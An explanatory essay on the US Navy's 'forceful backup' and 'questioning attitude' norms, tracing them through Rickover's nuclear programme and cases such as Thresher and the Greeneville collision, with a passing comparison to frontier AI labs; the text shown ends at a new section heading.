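# Forceful backup and questioning attitude: naval norms for speaking up, compared with practice in frontier AI labs

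## What do forceful backup and a questioning attitude ask of a sailor?

Forceful backup and a questioning attitude are two principles that the US Navy teaches to the people who operate its ships. A questioning attitude is the habit of asking and investigating when something seems wrong, before one is sure. Forceful backup is the duty to speak up and act when one knows that something is wrong, whatever the rank of the person making the mistake. Armed forces depend on obedience, but this duty can require a teenage recruit to contradict an officer. It addresses a problem that can arise in any organisation that handles something dangerous. The person who first notices a fault may have no power to fix it, and the person with the power may not want to hear about it. Veterans of the Navy's nuclear branch have recommended the two principles to power stations and oil companies. Companies that build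 advanced AI systems, where employees have lately raised safety concerns, face the same problem.

### Who stands watch over a reactor

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is the military and civilian organisation that designs, builds and runs the Navy's reactors. A government office called Naval Reactors runs the programme. According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the programme operated 97 reactors at the end of 2024, and nearly half of the Navy's major warships, including every aircraft carrier, were nuclear-powered. Federal law makes Naval Reactors responsible for propulsion plants from research and design to final disposal, and for selecting, training and assigning the people who work on them.

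Hyman G. Rickover built this organisation. In 1946, as a captain in the Navy's ship-design bureau, he went with a few colleagues to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. The Navy put him in charge of a new Nuclear Power Branch in August 1948, and USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, went to sea in 1955. He stayed in charge for more than 33 years. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, by the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that now includes Naval Reactors, recounts that Rickover was forced to retire in 1982, aged 82, after 63 years in uniform.

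By the programme's own account, its ships have travelled more than 177 million miles under nuclear power without a reactor accident. The crews cannot take all the credit, because the Department of Energy also describes the reactors as inherently stable, able to withstand sudden changes without immediate action by an operator.

Sailors run a ship and its reactor in shifts called watches. The group on duty is a watch team, and each member is a watchstander. Enlisted recruits attend a technical school in Charleston, South Carolina, then 24 weeks of Nuclear Power School, then another 24 weeks of classroom work and supervised watches on a moored training ship or at a land-based reactor in New York State. Officers, all of them college graduates, take a harder version of the academic course and the same practical training. Everyone must qualify on a working reactor before joining a ship, then qualify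 again from the beginning on arrival. Every officer must later pass a comprehensive examination given by Naval Reactors headquarters, and must complete a further course there in running the propulsion plant before commanding a nuclear-powered ship.

The captain has learned the operators' work, but the officer directly above an operator may know it less well. Derek Meier, a Navy-trained operator who now trains power-plant staff, recalls in Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations* that he arrived in Charleston straight from high school, having failed chemistry, and that in under two years the Navy certified people like him to run a reactor. Their supervisors were often fresh college graduates with far less experience than the sailors they supervised. On such a watch team, the person giving the order may well not be the one who knows the equipment best.

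### Sensing and knowing

The Chief of Naval Air Training's *Principles of Operational Excellence*, an undated card from the command that trains naval aviators, has a one-line instruction for each norm. For questioning attitude, it is "Speak up, ask, investigate when you sense or know something is not right." For forceful backup, it is "Speak up, ask and act when you know something is wrong."

The two lines overlap a good deal. The main difference is that a questioning attitude requires a sailor who only "senses" a problem to look for information, while forceful backup requires a sailor who knows of a problem to act. Suppose a watchstander hears an order to open a valve. If the order seems odd but she can't say why, she has to ask about it or check the procedure and the gauges. If she knows that a shipmate is working on the pipe behind that valve, she has to say that the order is wrong and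 make sure the valve stays shut until someone has settled the matter.

A sailor who waits until she is certain before speaking up will often be too late, but if she treats every hunch as knowledge, she will keep stopping work. The threshold for asking a question is lower so that she can first find out whether her hunch is right.

Nobody has drawn a precise line between the two norms. In the second part of Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations*, Meier sets a lower bar for forceful backup than the Navy's card does. He writes that anyone who "knows or suspects" that something is wrong must say so and has the power to force the matter. He uses "questioning attitude" for the feeling that something is about to go wrong, even outside the operator's own area. In *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, an article for oil and gas managers, Burnham, a retired nuclear-trained commander, associates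 a questioning attitude more with routine anticipation than with unease. Before any operation, he wants each crew member to ask what the worst outcome could be, which deviation is most likely, what its early signs would look like, and what to do about it. Neither veteran's interpretation is official, but both are consistent with the card on the main point, that doubt is already a reason to speak.

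Unlike the card, Meier also places an obligation on the person who hears the objection. A supervisor must accept the objection with an open mind and make sure everyone agrees that the problem has been dealt with before work continues. If the objection rests on ignorance, the supervisor corrects that later and does not belittle the question at the time. A junior sailor can do her duty by speaking up, but that protects nobody if the officer may nod and carry on. Meier admits that the supervisor's obligation is a burden, since a supervisor may have to answer hundreds of questions that point to no real fault before one does.

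The instruction to "act" has limits. Meier writes that forceful backup opens an argument about what is technically correct, and says explicitly that it does not excuse insubordination. Burnham writes that a crew could never deviate from a written procedure without formal approval from the chain of command, and that a sailor who thought a procedure was wrong submitted it for review. By action he mostly means stopping early, when things begin to go wrong. Drills, examinations and a reporting line that bypasses the captain support these norms, since a sentence on a card would not by itself embolden anyone.

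### The rest of the list

Instructors teach the two norms as part of a set. In guidance to the fleet, Adm. Phil Davidson, then commander of U.S. Fleet Forces, named six principles for standing a good watch (Davidson 2017, *Document*). Besides forceful backup and a questioning attitude, his list has integrity, level of knowledge, procedural compliance and formality. The other four principles make speaking up possible, or at least useful.

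Level of knowledge comes first in practice, because a watchstander who does not understand the plant cannot tell a fault from a normal fluctuation. According to the Department of Energy, Rickover wanted operators to know why they did a thing as well as what to do. A sailor needs that kind of knowledge to tell a superior that an order is mistaken. Procedural compliance, or following the approved written steps exactly, gives the whole watch team a common standard, so a junior member can point to a page instead of relying on her own judgement against an officer's. Formality means using fixed, standard language. Burnham describes two related habits. The person who receives an instruction repeats it word for word, and nobody gives orders in a hushed voice, so that people nearby can hear a mistake and step in.

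Integrity is the hardest of the set to define. Meier first learned it as doing the right thing when no one is looking. He writes in Power Magazine that after a series of violations, the Navy replaced this with a definition based on honesty and reliability in training, operations and maintenance, along with the moral courage to accept responsibility for one's actions. The change relied less on private conscience and required managers to make their expectations known and reasonable.

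The published lists are not identical, as the following comparison of four of them and a list of Rickover's own principles makes plain.

| List | Setting | Are the two norms on it? | How it differs from Davidson's six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Guidance to the fleet, 2017 | Both | |
| Chief of Naval Air Training | Naval aviation training, undated | Both | "Formal communications" for formality; adds risk management |
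| Power Magazine | A veteran's memory of nuclear school | Both | Adds ownership |
| Burnham | A veteran's account of the nuclear Navy | Both | Same six |
| DVIDS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Adm. Rickover Principles* (2023) | Navy graphic of Rickover's principles | Neither | Fifteen items, among them verbatim compliance and "face facts brutally" |

The Chief of Naval Air Training adds to the card the claim that virtually every mishap, on duty or off, can be traced to a breach of at least one of the seven principles. This is probably true but not very informative, because principles like "know your job" and "do the right thing" are so broad that an investigator can find a breach behind almost any accident, and would also find plenty of breaches on days without accidents.

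### How old the norms are, and how far they have spread

The evidence for crediting Rickover with both norms is thin. Burnham traces the six principles to the early 1950s but cites no document from the time. The Navy's 2023 graphic of Rickover's principles, distributed through the military media service DVIDS, includes conservative design, frequent inspections and a refusal to live with deficiencies, but neither questioning attitude nor forceful backup under those names. In *The Rickover Way* (1994), William Wegner, Rickover's deputy director from 1964 to 1979, gives a different list, with 73 principles for running a major government programme. The history is also hard to check. *Passing Rickover's Muster*, a U.S. Naval Institute article on the selection and training of the programme's people, reports that little had appeared in print on the subject beyond testimony to Congress and anecdotes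 about Rickover's interviews.

Meier, who enlisted before September 2001, remembers his first instructor drilling the principles into new trainees under their present names. The attitude behind them is older, and one of Rickover's best-known statements on responsibility comes close to it: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." If he is right, a watchstander who sees an error and keeps quiet is partly responsible for the result, even though someone else gave the order. Forceful backup seems to follow from this view, whoever coined the phrase.

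The wider Navy pressed the list on its crews after its ships had three collisions and a grounding in 2017. Two of the collisions killed 17 sailors in total. A review under Davidson concluded that rising operational demands had led commanders to rationalise declining standards in seamanship, watchstanding and teamwork, according to U.S. 7th Fleet. The Chief of Naval Operations ordered a pause in operations, and Davidson followed it with his guidance, in which he also warned that "can-do does not mean must-do". That October Vice Adm. Tom Rowden, who commanded the surface fleet, told the crew of the destroyer USS *Higgins* to keep asking what was wrong with the picture in front of them and said that every one of them had a voice, DVIDS reported.

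Neither admiral credited the nuclear programme by name, but the six principles were probably borrowed from it. They match the ones that nuclear veterans describe, and Davidson cited the Atlantic submarine force's work on "operational fundamentals" as an example when he ordered the other commands to review their own. The language now appears in general Navy documents. The U.S. Navy's *Core Attributes* include fostering a questioning attitude, and the U.S. Navy (2022) safety manual calls for a daily culture in which all personnel feel "empowered to provide backup", which is softer than the card's command to act. Abroad, the Australian Submarine Agency (2024), which is preparing Australia for nuclear-powered submarines, asks staff to have and promote a questioning attitude.

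Of the two norms, civil nuclear power has only the questioning attitude. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, set out nine traits of a good safety culture in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. One is a questioning attitude, which means that people avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies that might lead to error. The trait nearest to forceful backup is an "environment for raising concerns", in which personnel feel free to speak without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination. The Navy's card obliges the individual to speak and to act, while the NRC trait describes conditions that an employer should provide and leaves the individual free to use them.

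The reactors have a clear naval ancestry. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Atomic Energy Commission gave a team led by Naval Reactors the job of building the pressurized-water plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. No similar record links the norm to the Navy. The NRC explains its policy by failures at civil plants and does not mention the Navy. The Federal Register text of the policy (NRC, 2011) cites security officers who slept in a "ready room" while on shift, and it lists the lack of a questioning attitude among the weaknesses behind the case, along with poor oversight and barriers to raising concerns.

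The policy is also weaker than it sounds. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, notes with some sarcasm that the NRC called a positive safety culture important but took no steps to require one. The NRC is also revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), which questions whether the agency has weighed the combined effect of these changes on safety.

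### Words for raising a concern

A watch team settles most challenges on the spot. Escalation means taking a concern to a higher level of the organisation because the first level did not settle it. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act, whether through a protected internal channel, to an authority or in public. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing them. This happened to whistleblowers at the Millstone nuclear station, and the NRC responded in 1996 with a policy on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise safety concerns. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

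## How does the nuclear Navy get subordinates to challenge their seniors?

The Navy starts with qualification, in which a sailor proves that she can stand a particular watch, because she can't challenge a wrong order unless she knows enough to see that it is wrong. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, described the requirements to a House subcommittee after the Three Mile Island accident. Students took oral and written examinations and had to show on a land-based reactor that they could run the plant both normally and in a casualty, the Navy's word for an equipment failure or other emergency. Crews kept studying and practising casualty drills at sea, and the programme removed people who fell below its standards. Rickover also interviewed every officer candidate himself. He did not think that good college grades proved much, and he rejected anyone he could not trust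 to run a reactor responsibly at sea.

Qualification also gives junior sailors standing to challenge their seniors. Meier recalls in Power Magazine that shipmates looked down on newcomers of any rank until they had qualified on that ship's plant. He writes that Rickover's programme judged people by how much they knew, and that Rickover wanted technical discussion in "an atmosphere unembarrassed by any suggestion of authority". A qualified petty officer can therefore argue with a lieutenant on fairly even terms. The crew probably listens less to someone who has just come aboard, even though she may notice things they have stopped noticing.

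### Orders that everyone can hear

The Navy also uses the repeat-back, the word-for-word repetition of orders that Burnham describes. If the officer says, "Open valve four," the watchstander answers, "Open valve four, aye," and the officer confirms or corrects what he heard. This takes a few seconds and catches misheard numbers. It also lets the rest of the watch team hear the order twice before anyone carries it out, and the officer sometimes notices his own mistake when he hears the order repeated.

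A repeat-back checks that an order was heard correctly, not that it is a good order. *Silence*, an essay on why people keep quiet at work, describes a similar problem on the submarine USS *Santa Fe*, retelling a story made famous by its captain, David Marquet. Marquet had trained for a different class of submarine before the Navy switched his posting at the last minute. In his first days aboard, he gave an order that the *Santa Fe* could not carry out. Each person in the chain passed it on until it reached the sailor who had to execute it, who quietly replied that the ship could not do it. According to the essay, everyone in the chain had known that the order was wrong, though a second-hand account can't establish what each of them knew. Nobody objected until the order proved impossible to obey, so a dangerous order that was possible to obey might well have gone through.

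Marquet responded by giving fewer orders. He told the crew what he was trying to achieve and let them tell him how they would do it. His method extends a simpler habit of announcing an action before taking it. A watchstander says what she is about to do, and to which equipment, then pauses so that others can object. On a ship run in Marquet's way, an officer might say, "I intend to take the ship down to 400 feet," and the captain could agree, ask a question or refuse. To announce an intention, the officer has to have thought about whether the action is safe, while an officer who only relays an order can leave that thinking to whoever gave it.

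The *Santa Fe* went from the worst-performing submarine in the American fleet to the best, according to *Silence*. Her captain was the first to tell this story, and there is no similar ship for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new way of giving orders and how much from having a more attentive captain. The essay attributes the improvement to Marquet moving decisions to the people who already had the knowledge, so that less depended on juniors carrying bad news upwards. If so, the *Santa Fe* is only partly an example of forceful backup, because juniors had to contradict him less often.

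### From a question to a report

The duties described in the Navy's card and by Meier suggest an order for challenging a senior, though neither sets out a fixed script. The order runs from a question to a recommendation, then to an objection, an action and a report. The early steps are easy to take and let a senior correct himself without embarrassment. The later ones are for a senior who has heard the concern and is not dealing with it.

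Suppose the engineering officer of the watch, who runs the propulsion plant for that shift, orders a junior watchstander in the engine room to start the standby pump. The written procedure forbids starting the pump while its suction valve, which lets water in, is shut, because running dry can wreck the pump. Her panel shows that the valve is shut.

| Step | Illustrative words | What would settle the matter here |
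|---|---|---|
| Question | "Start the standby pump. Sir, my panel shows the suction valve shut. Is it open?" | The officer checks the valve and withdraws or explains the order |
| Recommendation | "Recommend we open the suction valve and verify it before we start the pump." | The officer gives a new order on those lines |
| Objection | "Sir, that order is wrong. The procedure forbids starting the pump with the valve shut." | The officer stops the job and they read the page together |
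| Action | "I am not starting the pump. It stays off until we have settled this." | The officer agrees to wait |
| Report | "Request that you call the engineer." | The engineer, who heads the department, or the captain decides |

She repeats the order at the first step so the officer knows she heard it, but she does not add "aye", because that would tell him she is about to comply.

The officer may insist for a good reason. Perhaps another sailor opened the valve a minute ago and the indicator has stuck. In that case he must explain this to her, and once she has verified it she can start the pump. Or he may want to depart from the procedure, which needs formal approval from the chain of command. If he has neither an explanation nor an approval and still repeats the order, she does not start the pump and asks again for the engineer. The officer can take her off the watch and put another sailor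 at the panel, but that sailor has learned the same procedure and has the same duty. If nobody backs down, the matter goes to the captain.

She takes a personal risk by refusing. Military law punishes disobedience of a lawful order, and Meier is clear that forceful backup does not excuse insubordination. Her best protection is the written procedure, because declining a step the Navy has forbidden is much easier to defend than refusing on her own judgement. If she has misread the procedure, she has delayed a pump by a few minutes.

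When danger is immediate, a subordinate may have to act before informing a senior. Oliver, a retired admiral who has written a book on Rickover's leadership, describes a night in the 1960s when he was in charge of the engineering watch on the submarine USS *George Washington Carver*. The crew was charging the ship's battery, and fans were carrying away the hydrogen this produced. The officer of the deck, who runs the whole ship during a watch, then ordered "Condition Baker", a routine inherited from diesel submarines. The crew shut every watertight door and ventilation flap before the ship rose to periscope depth, which cut off the airflow, and hydrogen built up around the battery. Oliver told the electrician to stop the charge, and only then informed the officer of the deck, over the ship's loudspeakers, that a charge had been in progress. The hydrogen level reached about seven and a half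 per cent, and by his account the gas becomes explosive at about eight.

Oliver stopped something under his own control and then told the officer of the deck the fact he had missed, without countermanding him. Some hours later he wrote a letter through the chain of command to the head of the submarine force, explaining why the routine was dangerous on nuclear ships. He assumed the first senior officer with the authority would cancel it everywhere. Three years later he joined USS *Nautilus* and found her crew still using it. He stopped it there, but he admits that the ship's other problems then absorbed him and he did not pursue the wider issue. Oliver believes the same hazard destroyed USS *Scorpion*, which sank with her whole crew in 1968, although the official investigation could not identify a cause. His challenge on watch worked within minutes, but his letter seems to have changed nothing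 outside his own ship. The duty to keep going until someone has dealt with a mistake is much harder to carry out by letter, when the writer has moved to another job and nobody has to reply.

### What the senior owes in return

Juniors will not go through these steps often if the first attempt goes badly. Kelvington, in *Check Your Ego At The Hatch*, an essay for fellow naval officers, warns that a leader who reacts poorly to bad news will stop receiving it. His submarine, USS *San Juan*, failed a major inspection at the end of an otherwise successful deployment. Afterwards its officers cut down on sarcasm, because it implies that the speaker already knows the right answer, and banned excuses such as "That's the way it's always been." They also came to welcome outside inspectors, since a crew on a long deployment can drift from the standard without noticing. The submarine later won its squadron's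 award for battle effectiveness, but it also had a change in leadership and extra oversight in that period, so the new habits can't fully explain the improvement.

Meier adds that a supervisor who receives a challenge must explain why the order or procedure is or is not correct, and say how to continue. He thinks this is difficult for both sides because juniors fear being proved wrong, while seniors grow comfortable in their own knowledge and take offence at questions. He also names staff turnover and complacency after success as the most common reasons the principles stop working.

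The same obligation applies above the level of the individual submarine. In the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Intent for the United States Submarine Force and Supporting Organizations* (2018), the admirals in charge of the submarine force told squadron commanders, who each oversee several submarines, to remain approachable so that captains would never hesitate to discuss a problem. They also asked squadron commanders to back up a captain who needs to say "Not Yet" when a schedule has gone off plan.

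When nobody objects, Naval Reactors also requires management to carry out a thorough and critical examination itself. The best-known outside account of this rule comes from the investigation into the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in February 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle at launch, but its managers had treated this as a maintenance matter and seen no need for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with Naval Reactors and two other programmes that had largely avoided accidents. According to the report, Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions and "bad news", and its leaders continually emphasised management's duty to examine matters critically when there was no minority opinion.

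Under this rule, a manager at Naval Reactors who hears no objections is supposed to do more work, whereas in many organisations the manager can take silence as agreement and move on. The Board did not think NASA had the same attitude. The Board's interviews showed that dissenting views had difficulty moving up through the agency, even though NASA ran an anonymous safety reporting system.

NASA's (2003) study of the Navy's submarine programmes describes how the rule worked in practice. A critical decision needed the agreement of every relevant technical manager as well as the programme manager. Several sections with overlapping responsibilities looked at the same problem, so an issue with one component could bring in the specialists for that component, the surrounding fluid system and the affected ship. Rickover wanted staff who could argue forcefully for views they opposed as well as for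 their own, and he wanted important arguments in writing because weaknesses were easier to see that way. The programme also ran a three-hour seminar on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, where instructors stressed that managers must seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people in the programme had received this training since 1996.

Both accounts date from 2003 and describe Naval Reactors largely as its own leaders presented it. A Naval Reactors official co-signed NASA's description as accurate. The Board's comparison includes no count of how often a dissenter changed a decision, so the accounts are better evidence of what the leaders demanded than of what happened in a typical meeting.

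### The line to Naval Reactors

A captain can be mistaken too, or can play down a problem that reflects badly on the ship, so the programme has a way for information to leave the ship without going through the ordinary fleet command. Rickover told Congress that he required the commanding officer of every nuclear-powered ship to write to him periodically about problems with the propulsion plant and to include a summary of the crew's training. NASA found that by 2003 captains were writing to the director of Naval Reactors monthly when their ships were in maintenance and quarterly when they were operational.

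Besides the captains, the heads of Naval Reactors' field offices at shipyards and laboratories wrote to the director every two weeks and spoke to him privately at least that often, as did the heads of the main contractors. Each writer had to discuss the letter's subject with the responsible engineer at headquarters, which made it harder to complain about people behind their backs or leave a problem unaddressed. In all, about 40 people reported directly to the director. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term and direct access to the Secretary of the Navy on nuclear matters, so he can risk being unpopular.

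Rickover's staff and separate fleet examining boards also inspected the crews, and Rickover reviewed the results, so an inspector might find a problem that a captain had left out of his letter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed this kind of redundancy, in which problems reach decision-makers quickly and by more than one path, among the main reasons for the programme's success.

The line carries letters from captains and managers, so a junior sailor's worry enters it only if one of them writes it down or an inspector notices it. A quarterly letter is also too slow to settle an immediate disagreement, such as one about a pump. The line covers only the reactor and its propulsion plant. According to Oliver, about 90 per cent of the responsibility for a nuclear submarine lay with the traditional Navy, whose organisations were slow in the early days to adapt to the dangers of greater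 speed and depth.

### A warning that reached the captain

The loss of USS *Thresher* is an example of that second gap. The nuclear-powered submarine sank off New England in April 1963, killing everyone aboard. Oliver writes that most people blame a brazed pipe joint that came apart and let seawater flood an electrical panel. The reactor shut down, ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks, and the submarine could not recover.

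The Navy's Bureau of Ships had seen the danger in such joints. The previous year, it had told the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard to keep at least one ultrasonic testing team working throughout the *Thresher*'s stay in the yard and to examine as many joints as possible. When the inspections became difficult, the shipyard stopped testing, and nobody inspected the joints during the last four months before the fatal dive. The official investigation found that the shipyard had sometimes treated specifications as goals rather than requirements. It also found that the *Thresher*'s commanding officer had received a copy of the decision not to follow the bureau's instructions.

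Oliver does not report what the captain did with it. If he let it pass, the pressures Oliver describes make that easy to understand. A captain who refused a technical decision in those years stood alone against officers who outranked him and had more technical training, and they reminded him that he was delaying the schedule and costing the Navy hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Sending the captain a copy also shifted the burden to him, because the shipyard had already made the decision and he would have had to start a fight to undo it.

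The Navy reacted by reducing its dependence on individual captains. It immediately restricted how deep all submarines could dive, according to a 2003 statement to Congress by Rear Adm. Paul Sullivan that SpaceRef published. A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations. Within two months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that under SUBSAFE a manager can't waive a requirement without approval from the separate organisations that own the requirement and check compliance. A shipyard today would find it much harder to stop its inspections.

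Captains still have to refuse sometimes. Oliver describes a case on USS *Plunger*, nearly twenty years after the *Thresher* was lost. The President wanted a submarine to track a Soviet one across the Pacific, and only the *Plunger* could get there in time, but she had a fault that needed about forty hours of work. The squadron commander did not think the fault was important and ordered the captain to sea immediately. After a couple of hours' thought, the captain replied that his superior would have to find a different commander if he wanted the ship to sail unrepaired. She sailed two days later and completed the mission, and both men went on to become admirals. The captain could not overrule his superior, only make him choose between waiting and replacing him, and it helped that the repair was short.

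### Who decides

At every stage the senior person keeps the authority to decide. Under the 2018 guidance to the submarine force, squadron commanders should respect a captain's "ultimate authority and responsibility", and the captain may make "decisions outside the book" when the situation calls for it. So a captain who has heard a junior out can still overrule her, even if she relies on written procedure as the engine-room watchstander did. Unless the order is unlawful, she then has to carry it out or face the consequences. The Navy works this way partly because a crew can't vote on what to do in an emergency. After HMS *Victoria* sank in an 1893 collision that several officers had seen coming, one captain testified that there was "extreme danger" in acting against a competent officer's order on the spur of the moment.

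The duty also applies within the chain of command. Under the 2018 guidance, the chief of the boat, the senior enlisted sailor on a submarine, owes the captain "forceful backup" and, when appropriate, a dissenting viewpoint. He may also consult a network of senior enlisted leaders ashore, but the admirals remind him that his only chain of command is through the captain. Sailors have other routes, such as an inspector general, but the Navy doesn't teach these as forceful backup.

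Veterans disagree about how far a prudent person should go in challenging seniors. Meier thinks anyone who suspects a fault is responsible for speaking up, and he promises supervisors that they will benefit. Oliver thinks it is never wrong to be right about a technical issue, but he advises officers to choose their battles carefully. He writes that nearly every senior takes a challenge to his authority personally, with Rickover the exception. The Navy's card doesn't include Oliver's advice about choosing battles, but many sailors have probably heard it.

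## Do people trained to speak up do so when it counts?

Cmdr. Scott Waddle, who took command of the nuclear-powered attack submarine USS *Greeneville* in 1999, ran it under the motto "Safety, Efficiency, Backup", which sailors of many ranks could repeat. On 9 February 2001, the submarine surfaced underneath the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese fishing vessel that a high school used for training, and sank it south of Oahu, Hawaii. Nine of the 35 people on the *Ehime Maru* died. Several men on the submarine had doubts or information that might have prevented the collision.

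Two detailed investigations followed the USS Greeneville collision. Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues reported to the Pacific Fleet in *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (2001), after 12 days of testimony. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report in 2005.

### What the *Greeneville*'s watch team knew

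The submarine went to sea that day only to entertain 16 civilian guests. The programme included steep dives and climbs, fast turns, a look through the periscope, and finally an emergency ascent. In an emergency ascent, the crew uses high-pressure air to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, and the submarine rises rapidly and cannot be stopped. Lunch had overrun, and the demonstrations started 46 minutes late.

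A submerged submarine finds other ships mainly by passive sonar, which gives the direction of a noise but not its distance. To estimate distance, the submarine holds one steady course for about three minutes, then another, while the crew watches how quickly the direction of the noise changes. If it hardly changes, the other ship may be far away, or it may be on a collision course. Sonar picked up the *Ehime Maru* at 12:32, about 20 nautical miles to the north. The *Greeneville* headed north for most of the next hour, so the direction barely moved, and the sonar supervisor assumed that the ship was distant and told Waddle so. By the end of the fast turns, at 13:31, the *Ehime Maru* was about 6,000 yards away, while the submarine's computer still showed it at 14,000 yards and moving away.

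Waddle then told the officer of the deck, a junior officer with little time at sea in that job, to get to periscope depth in five minutes. Waddle testified that following his standing orders took at least eight. He said he had wanted to give a slow, methodical officer a goal. The officer thought the order unusual, but he skipped the briefing at which the sonar supervisor and others would have compared what they knew. The submarine held its first course for about 90 seconds. Nathman and colleagues found that three minutes would have shown the sonar team the other ship's direction changing quickly, which is the sign that a ship is close.

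The fire control technician, who uses the computer to turn sonar data into estimates of distance and course, had the most important information. At 13:37:48, while the submarine was rising, he updated the estimate for the *Ehime Maru* from 16,000 yards to 4,000 and closing, but the ship was about 2,500 yards away. Waddle's standing orders required a report on any ship that close, but the technician testified that he had not noticed the figure because he was rushing and concentrating on a newly detected ship.

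The technician noticed about two minutes later, when the estimate was 3,000 yards. In the meantime, the officer of the deck and Waddle had both looked through the periscope and announced that they saw nothing close. The technician had also seen nothing on the screen that relays the periscope's view. He concluded that the computer was wrong and decided to change the estimate to 9,000 yards. He had a little over two minutes to mention the 3,000-yard figure before the emergency ascent began.

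The periscope search was a poor reason to discard the computer's correct answer. The submarine spent 66 seconds at periscope depth, whereas Navy guidance calls for more than three minutes of searching. The *Ehime Maru* was white and the air was hazy. That morning the navigator had struggled to find a white-hulled trawler again in the same haze, but he didn't mention this to the officer who relieved him. Waddle also searched believing that no ship was near, partly because of the sonar supervisor and the computer. The technician then dropped the computer's answer because Waddle had seen nothing. Each man wrongly took the other's view as independent confirmation.

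Other people had smaller pieces of the picture, according to the two investigations.

| Who | What he had noticed | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | The five-minute order was unusual, and the positions of the ships to the north were unclear | Relayed the captain's orders |
| Executive officer, the second in command | The order was aggressive, and he expected another course change before the ascent | Assumed that the captain and the officer of the deck had enough information |
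| Sonar operator | The *Ehime Maru*'s signal was relatively strong | Said he told the sonar supervisor, who did not recall it |
| Capt. Robert Brandhuber, chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force | Events were moving faster than he would have allowed | Planned to discuss it with Waddle back in port |

One man did behave as the Navy teaches. An off-duty sonar technician who had joined the crew that year was helping in the sonar room when he saw a pattern on the display that he thought meant a ship was closing. He told the supervisor, then asked the fire control technician in the control room, who disagreed. He still wasn't satisfied and went to the executive officer, who checked the screens. They eventually worked out that the submarine's own speed had caused the pattern. Nathman and colleagues concluded that he had been asking about a different ship. They called the exchange the expected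 standard and noted that nobody did the same for the *Ehime Maru*.

### Why nobody pressed the captain

The crew admired Waddle and does not seem to have feared him. Few sailors wanted to leave the ship, and watchstanders felt safer when he was in the control room. The NTSB suspected that his popularity had worked against him, because the crew acted as though the surface was clear if he thought it was. Shortly before the ascent to periscope depth, he announced that he had "a good feel" for the contacts, and the investigators judged that this discouraged his crew from offering backup.

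Every crew member interviewed said that he had never doubted the captain's assessment. These accounts call for some caution, since it is easier to admit to misplaced trust than to a doubt one kept quiet about, and several of these men faced discipline. But the fire control technician testified to the Navy under immunity, and he too described a doubt that had gone away and didn't claim to have been too frightened to speak.

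Waddle's way of commanding made it harder to disagree with him. During the dives and turns he chose the courses, speeds and depths himself, and the officer of the deck repeated them to the helm. The technician called the officer a "mouthpiece". According to Nathman and colleagues, Waddle gave orders this way in all demanding manoeuvres, even with his most experienced officers. When the executive officer reminded him of the time, he replied, "I know what I am doing."

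In March 2000 the admiral in charge of the Pacific submarine force told Waddle not to "run too fast" and to give his crew the opportunity to grow. In January 2001, weeks before the collision, the navigator told Waddle that his officers were losing valuable training and might not act decisively on the coming deployment. Waddle answered that they would learn from seeing him do it correctly. So a subordinate had raised the problem directly with the captain, who disagreed and carried on, which the Navy's rules allow.

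*NTSB report on collision of USS Greeneville and Ehime Maru* (2005), a post on the blog Off the Deck, reproduces a passage of the NTSB's report that attributes the teamwork problems "in part" to Waddle's "overly directive style", particularly towards the officer of the deck, but also faults key watchstanders for their own failures. The NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* gives the probable cause as inadequate interaction and communication among the captain, the officer of the deck, the fire control technician and the sonar supervisor. Shared blame seems fair, because Waddle's style does not explain why the technician failed to read out a number that his orders told him to report.

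The guests made matters worse. Six to eight of them stood around the technician's station and blocked his way to a paper chart where he was supposed to plot nearby ships. He stopped updating it and told nobody. The NTSB concluded that he was reluctant to interrupt Waddle, who was busy with the visitors. The technician told the court of inquiry that the guests had not interfered with his duties, but he may have misjudged their effect. Brandhuber acknowledged that they affected him. At lunch he was surprised to learn that the submarine was at her test depth, a classified figure, and he decided not to raise it in front of them.

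Brandhuber outranked Waddle, but under Navy regulations he was a passenger with no authority over the ship. He thought Waddle was working within his capabilities, so he waited. But forceful backup doesn't require authority. DVIDS reported that Adm. Fargo, the Pacific Fleet commander, recommended an admonishment because Brandhuber should have challenged the hurried periscope check.

The Navy punished several people for keeping quiet, as well as the captain, Waddle, for running the ship badly. It found Waddle guilty of dereliction of duty and of negligently hazarding a vessel, and he retired that year. The fire control technician went before a disciplinary hearing for failing to report an approaching ship. The Navy admonished the sonar supervisor, partly for poor backup. Every submarine's officers must now study the case each year.

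A stricter duty to object would probably not have saved the *Ehime Maru*, because nobody on the submarine was certain that an order was wrong. The failure came earlier, when a questioning attitude should have led the technician to mention the computer's reading even if he didn't believe it. Had he said, "Sir, I have that ship at 3,000 yards," the captain could have looked again. The 4,000-yard rule existed so that a technician would report a close ship without first deciding whether he believed the reading. But the rule depended on a hurried man noticing a figure on a crowded display, and an automatic alarm might have been more reliable.

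### Groundings where nobody had looked

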